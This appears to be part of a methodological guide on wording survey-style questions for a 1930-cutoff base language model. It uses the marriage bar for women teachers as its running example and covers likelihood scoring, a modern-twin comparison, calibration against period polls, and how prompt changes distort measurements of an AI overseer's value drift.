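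The opposite mistake is to reject a period phrase because it sounds modern. A speaker in the 1927 debate talked of "taking the sex bias out of it", and Maguire (1927), an officer of a civil servants' association, wrote of "the Marriage Bar", a term historians still use for such rules. Terms also vary by country. England began replacing its school boards with local education authorities in 1902, so "school board" suits an American question and "education committee" an English one.

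Presuppositions are harder to find because they don't depend on vocabulary. In 1937 Gallup asked Americans whether they would vote for a woman for president "if she were qualified in every other respect". Every word fits the period, but the question assumes that being a woman is a disqualification.

Yakura and colleagues also rejected survey questions that only looked like moral ones. The answer to whether someone had been to church in the past week is a report, and the answer to whether lotteries would encourage gambling is a prediction. "Do married women teach as well as single women?" has a similar fault, because a model could answer yes and still say that married women should resign.

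### Choosing a document and its author

A base model continues documents, so the question needs to be part of a document. Three document forms common before 1930 would suit this question. The openings here are invented.

| Form | Opening | Likely author |
|---|---|---|
| Debate report | The Society debated the motion, "That women teachers should resign their positions on marriage." On a vote, the motion was | Secretary of an educated club |
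| Letter to an editor | Sir,—You ask whether a woman teacher should resign her position on marriage. In my opinion she | Someone with a strong view |
| Advice column | "Schoolmistress" asks whether she should resign her position on marriage. Our advice is that she | Editor used to giving firm guidance |

The debate report suits likelihood scoring because its answer is one short word, "carried" or "lost". The model may assign "carried" a higher probability whatever the motion, so the researcher should also try the opposite motion, that women teachers should keep their positions after marriage. Suppose that talkie gives "carried" 70% for the first motion and 60% for the second, counting only those two words. Support for resignation is then the average of 70% and the 40% for "lost" on the second motion, or 55%, a much narrower majority than the first motion alone would have suggested.

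Every prompt form selects a class of author, and opinion differed greatly between classes. *Jobs and Marriage* (Coyle, 1928), a discussion guide published by the Young Women's Christian Associations, reports two American studies. In the first, Lorine Pruette questioned 354 men through an employment agency that mostly filled clerical, commercial and professional posts. Of the 314 who answered, 65% thought a married woman should devote her time to the home. The second covered the husbands of 100 successful professional women; 86 favoured their wives' work, and only one definitely opposed it. A prompt that resembles a professional women's magazine and one that resembles a clerks' newspaper could produce a similar contrast, even if neither contains a modern word.

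No single form is right. Using several shows how much the verdict depends on the speaker, and a researcher who averages the verdicts has to choose how to weight them. Even a parliamentary debate is a selective source. Early in the 1927 debate, an official count found only 33 members present, too few to continue, and the House stopped until more arrived.

### Offering answers without hiding others

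A yes-or-no question would hide an answer that was official policy in London. The 1923 rule exempted women whose husbands had deserted them or were unable to support them. With that exception and a phrase from a 1919 speech in Hansard, the options might be:

1. Yes, in every case.
2. Yes, unless her husband has deserted her or is incapacitated from supporting her.
3. No, she should be entitled to carry on her work after being married.

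Even a careful list of answers can leave out some that few people today would think of. Women civil servants who had to leave on marriage could take a lump sum in place of their pension rights, and some feared that the 1927 bill would take this payment away. The seconder proposed letting each woman choose between her post and the payment. It is therefore better to collect free answers first and add any that recur to the list.

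An agreement scale is less out of place in 1930 than it looks. Coyle includes an attitude test with 13 statements, such as "No self-respecting man would let his wife work", each with five possible answers from true to false. A researcher could give talkie that test almost unchanged. A 1913 model has probably seen much less material like this.

Dividing by length makes up for the second option's extra words, but not for unusual phrases such as "incapacitated from supporting her". One remedy is to measure how much the question raises each answer's probability:

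score(a) = ln P(a | q) − ln P(a | q₀)

Here *q* is the full question and q₀ is a neutral opening, such as "The answer was as follows:". Suppose the second option has a log probability of −30 after the question and −38 after the neutral opening, while the third has −25 and −30. The third is more probable in both cases, but the question raised the second option's log probability by 8 and the third's by only 5, so the second gets the higher score. This correction is biased toward answers that repeat words from the question, so the options should each share about the same number of words with the question.

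A simple check is to swap answers between unrelated questions and see whether their probabilities fall. When Yakura and colleagues did this with 12 sentences on base talkie, the average negative log probability per token rose from 4.605 to 5.373, so the typical probability of each token fell by more than half. Base talkie's probabilities therefore reflect whether an answer belongs with its question. This check is weak, because a model could pass it by matching topics without having a stable verdict.

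Whoever classifies the free answers should preferably not see which wording produced each one. The categories should include "no verdict" and "misread the question". In a related task, Yakura and colleagues had three people score 60 predictions of a model's answer from 0 to 5, mainly by whether the prediction took the same side as the answer. The three scores never differed by more than one point, but they matched exactly for only 58% of the predictions. Yakura and colleagues told the scorers to ignore fluency, period style and modern vocabulary, which is a good rule for classifying free answers too.

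### Testing the wording on two models

If talkie answers the two versions of a prompt differently, the cause could be an anachronism in the modern version or a slant in its wording that would affect any reader of English. Asking a modern model both versions helps to separate these causes. The *talkie-1930-13b* release from talkie-lm includes a modern twin for controlled comparisons. The twin has had no chat tuning, so the fair comparison is with base talkie.

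This gives four measurements. Let *y* be the percentage of answers that let the teacher keep her post. The interaction is talkie's wording gap minus the twin's:

I = (y_talkie, modern − y_talkie, period) − (y_twin, modern − y_twin, period)

The numbers here are invented.

| | Period wording | Modern wording | Wording gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie | 30% | 48% | 18 points |
| Modern twin | 85% | 93% | 8 points |

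The interaction is 18 − 8 = 10 points, which suggests that the modern wording affects talkie more than a model trained on such language. But the twin started at 85% and had little room to rise. The modern wording multiplied talkie's odds of letting the teacher stay by 2.2 (from 0.43 to 0.92) and the twin's by 2.3 (from 5.7 to 13.3), so in odds it affected both models about equally. If the twin had risen only to 87%, its odds would have been multiplied by 1.2, and the effect on talkie would be larger on both scales. A researcher should choose the main scale before seeing the results and report the results on both scales.

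With 200 independent answers in each cell, the 95% interval for the 10-point interaction runs from about −1 to 21, which includes zero. With 1,000 answers in each cell, it runs from about 5 to 15.

Each cell needs several paraphrases, because more answers to the same prompt can't show whether another paraphrase would give a different result. If talkie's results ranged from 24% to 36% across five period versions and from 41% to 56% across five modern ones, the modern wording would clearly matter. But if the period versions alone ranged from 20% to 50%, an 18-point gap would be unremarkable.

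The twin is an imperfect control. Yakura and colleagues note that no available model differs from a historical one in its cutoff alone, though they recommend the twin as a closer comparison than the one they used. The period wording may also lead the twin to imitate writing from 1930. That would lower the twin's percentage in that cell and widen its wording gap, so the interaction would understate the effect on talkie.

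A present-day poll can help detect such imitation. In a recent YouGov survey, 88% of Americans approved of a married woman working in business or industry when her husband could support her. If the twin approves about 88% of the time when the question is in modern wording but only 40% of the time when it is in period wording, it is probably imitating the past.

### Calibrating on answers that survive

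Before trusting talkie on an open question, a researcher can ask it questions whose period answers are on record. Pruette's survey is unusually suitable because it predates the cutoff and its answer options survive in Coyle. In the survey, 65% chose the home, and 31% thought a married woman should work outside the home if she wished, except when young children needed her. The other 4% chose one of two more radical options. The researcher could give talkie the same four options. A close match would be weaker evidence than it seems, since the results may be in talkie's training data and the survey covered young clerks rather than the whole public.

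The best-known figure on married women working comes from a 1936 Gallup poll, six years after talkie's cutoff. Gallup reports that 18% approved of a married woman earning money if her husband could support her and that 72% disapproved. *Gallups galore*, a sample of old polls, prints a shorter question, with 18% yes and 82% no. Leaving out people with no opinion doesn't explain the difference, because that would turn 18 and 72 into 20 and 80. Anyone who wants to calibrate a model to within a few points of this poll should first find the original record.

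Pruette's men also look more liberal than Gallup's sample, with 35% accepting some outside work for wives, compared with 18%. Opinion may have hardened during the Depression, but Pruette and Gallup also asked different people different questions. Pruette offered a middle option with an exception for young children, while Gallup specified that the husband could support his wife.

Comparing the order of several answers is safer than comparing exact percentages. In 1937, 66% of Americans favoured letting women serve on juries, but only 33% would have voted for a woman for president. A year later, 37% favoured appointing a woman to the Supreme Court. Talkie should answer yes more often about women jurors than about a woman president, however often it says yes in general.

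Documented decisions are useful when no poll exists, but they record only what institutions did. A report held by the Maryland State Archives, probably from the 1910s, found that 37 of 48 large American cities did not keep women teachers after they married. Montana Women's History's *The Debate over Employing Married Women as Teachers* recounts that three candidates who supported married teachers lost a school board election in Billings in 1927. In the same month, the bill in the Commons failed by only 21 votes, according to Maguire. With evidence this divided, a model that gave one side 99% would be suspect.

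Questions of degree need a further check, because "very unjust" may be a stronger phrase in one period than in another. Anchoring vignettes, the short stories that survey researchers use to compare people's standards, could help. The researcher might ask how unjust the marriage rule is, and then how unjust it is to pay a teacher a week late and to dismiss a teacher on a false charge of theft. If talkie ranks the rule as less unjust than the late wages, and people in 2040 rank it as more unjust than the false charge, they disagree about more than how to use the scale. This works only if both understand the stories in the same way, so the stories should avoid anything that has become a subject of moral dispute.

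### What wording does to a measurement of drift

Suppose an organisation uses talkie as a fixed reference for an AI overseer. It asks both models the question about the teacher in 2030 and again in 2040. If talkie's parameters, the prompt and the sampling settings stay the same, the distribution of talkie's answers will too. Small samples of answers will still vary by chance, but likelihood scoring avoids this variation.

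Call talkie's answer in good period wording *r* and the error from a modern prompt *w*. If the overseer's answer in year *t* is O_t, the distance between the models is

D_t = O_t − (r + w)

and the change between two audits is

D_2040 − D_2030 = O_2040 − O_2030

The wording error cancels out. In the invented figures for talkie, *r* is 30% and *w* is 18 points. The example also assumes that the overseer favours keeping the teacher 80% of the time in 2030 and 90% in 2040, with either wording.

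| Prompt | Distance in 2030 | Distance in 2040 | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern both times | 32 | 42 | +10 |
| Period both times | 50 | 60 | +10 |
| Modern in 2030, period in 2040 | 32 | 60 | +28 |

Either prompt gives the right change if the organisation uses the same one in every audit. But the distance in 2030 is 32 points with one prompt and 50 with the other, so a statement such as "the overseer is 32 points from 1930" depends heavily on the prompt's wording. Revising the prompt between audits adds 18 points of apparent drift that the overseer did not cause.

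Talkie's answer also cancels out of the equation, along with its error, so the organisation could have measured the change on this question from the overseer's answers alone. Talkie is still useful as a reference for judging how large a change is compared with a historical difference, and for checking the test setup. If talkie's own answers change between audits, the software, the chat format or the scoring must have changed.

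The wording error cancels only when the differences are signed. Suppose the overseer moves from 40% to 50% and the organisation measures only the size of the distance. The distance from talkie's 30% grows from 10 to 20 points, but the distance from the 48% produced by the wording error shrinks from 8 to 2. Such errors also aren't guaranteed to cancel in cosine similarity, which ProgressGym used to compare lists of values.

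Long-running opinion series have the same problem when their questions change. Our World in Data's *US opinion on wives working 1936-1998* (2017), for example, combines polls that asked slightly different questions up to 1970 with polls that asked a single fixed question from 1972 onward. An organisation that revises its prompt can measure the effect on talkie at any time by asking it both versions. It can do the same for the old overseer only if it has kept that overseer or asked it both versions before retiring it.

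A fixed prompt can't guarantee that the overseer will keep reading its words the same way. PBS's *Women at Work* makes this point about the Gallup question, which later surveys repeated almost unchanged. Early in the twentieth century, one man's income usually supported a family by the standards of its class, and people often thought that a working wife was taking a job from another family's breadwinner. By the end of the century, one income usually wasn't enough except in the top professions. Approval rose enormously, but people in 1936 and 1998 were judging different situations.

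The same could happen to an overseer in ten years. One precaution is to also ask, from the first audit onward, a second version that spells out the circumstances, such as that her husband earns enough for both and that other teachers are easy to find. If the overseer moves from 80% to 90% on the short version but only from 80% to 83% on the detailed one, much of the apparent change in values may be a change in how it interprets the short question. Testing Talkie can't reveal this, because its interpretation hasn't changed.

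### What a study should report

Yakura and colleagues propose reporting standards for experiments in which people talk to historical models, and several of them apply here. A study of an era's judgments should report:

- **The exact prompts.** This includes any chat format or hidden instructions, every answer option, the document form, the sampling settings and the model version. It also includes the period texts that supplied the wording.
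- **All the paraphrases.** Readers need the results for each one, including those that the researchers tried and dropped, with the reasons.
- **The wording gap.** The report should give it in percentage points and in odds, with its uncertainty, next to the spread among ordinary paraphrases. If the study used a modern twin, it should give all four cells and not only the interaction.
- **The training and tuning history.** Readers need to know the corpus and its cutoff, who or what wrote the tuning examples, and which models judged them. A separate safety filter matters too, and the report should say whether it can change answers or only hide them.
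- **The calibration results.** These should include the questions the model got wrong, the date of each period source and the people it describes.
- **Refusals, misreadings and unclear answers.** The study should count them separately for each wording. If talkie misreads 5% of the period prompts and 30% of the modern ones, leaving those answers out could create a wording gap or hide one.
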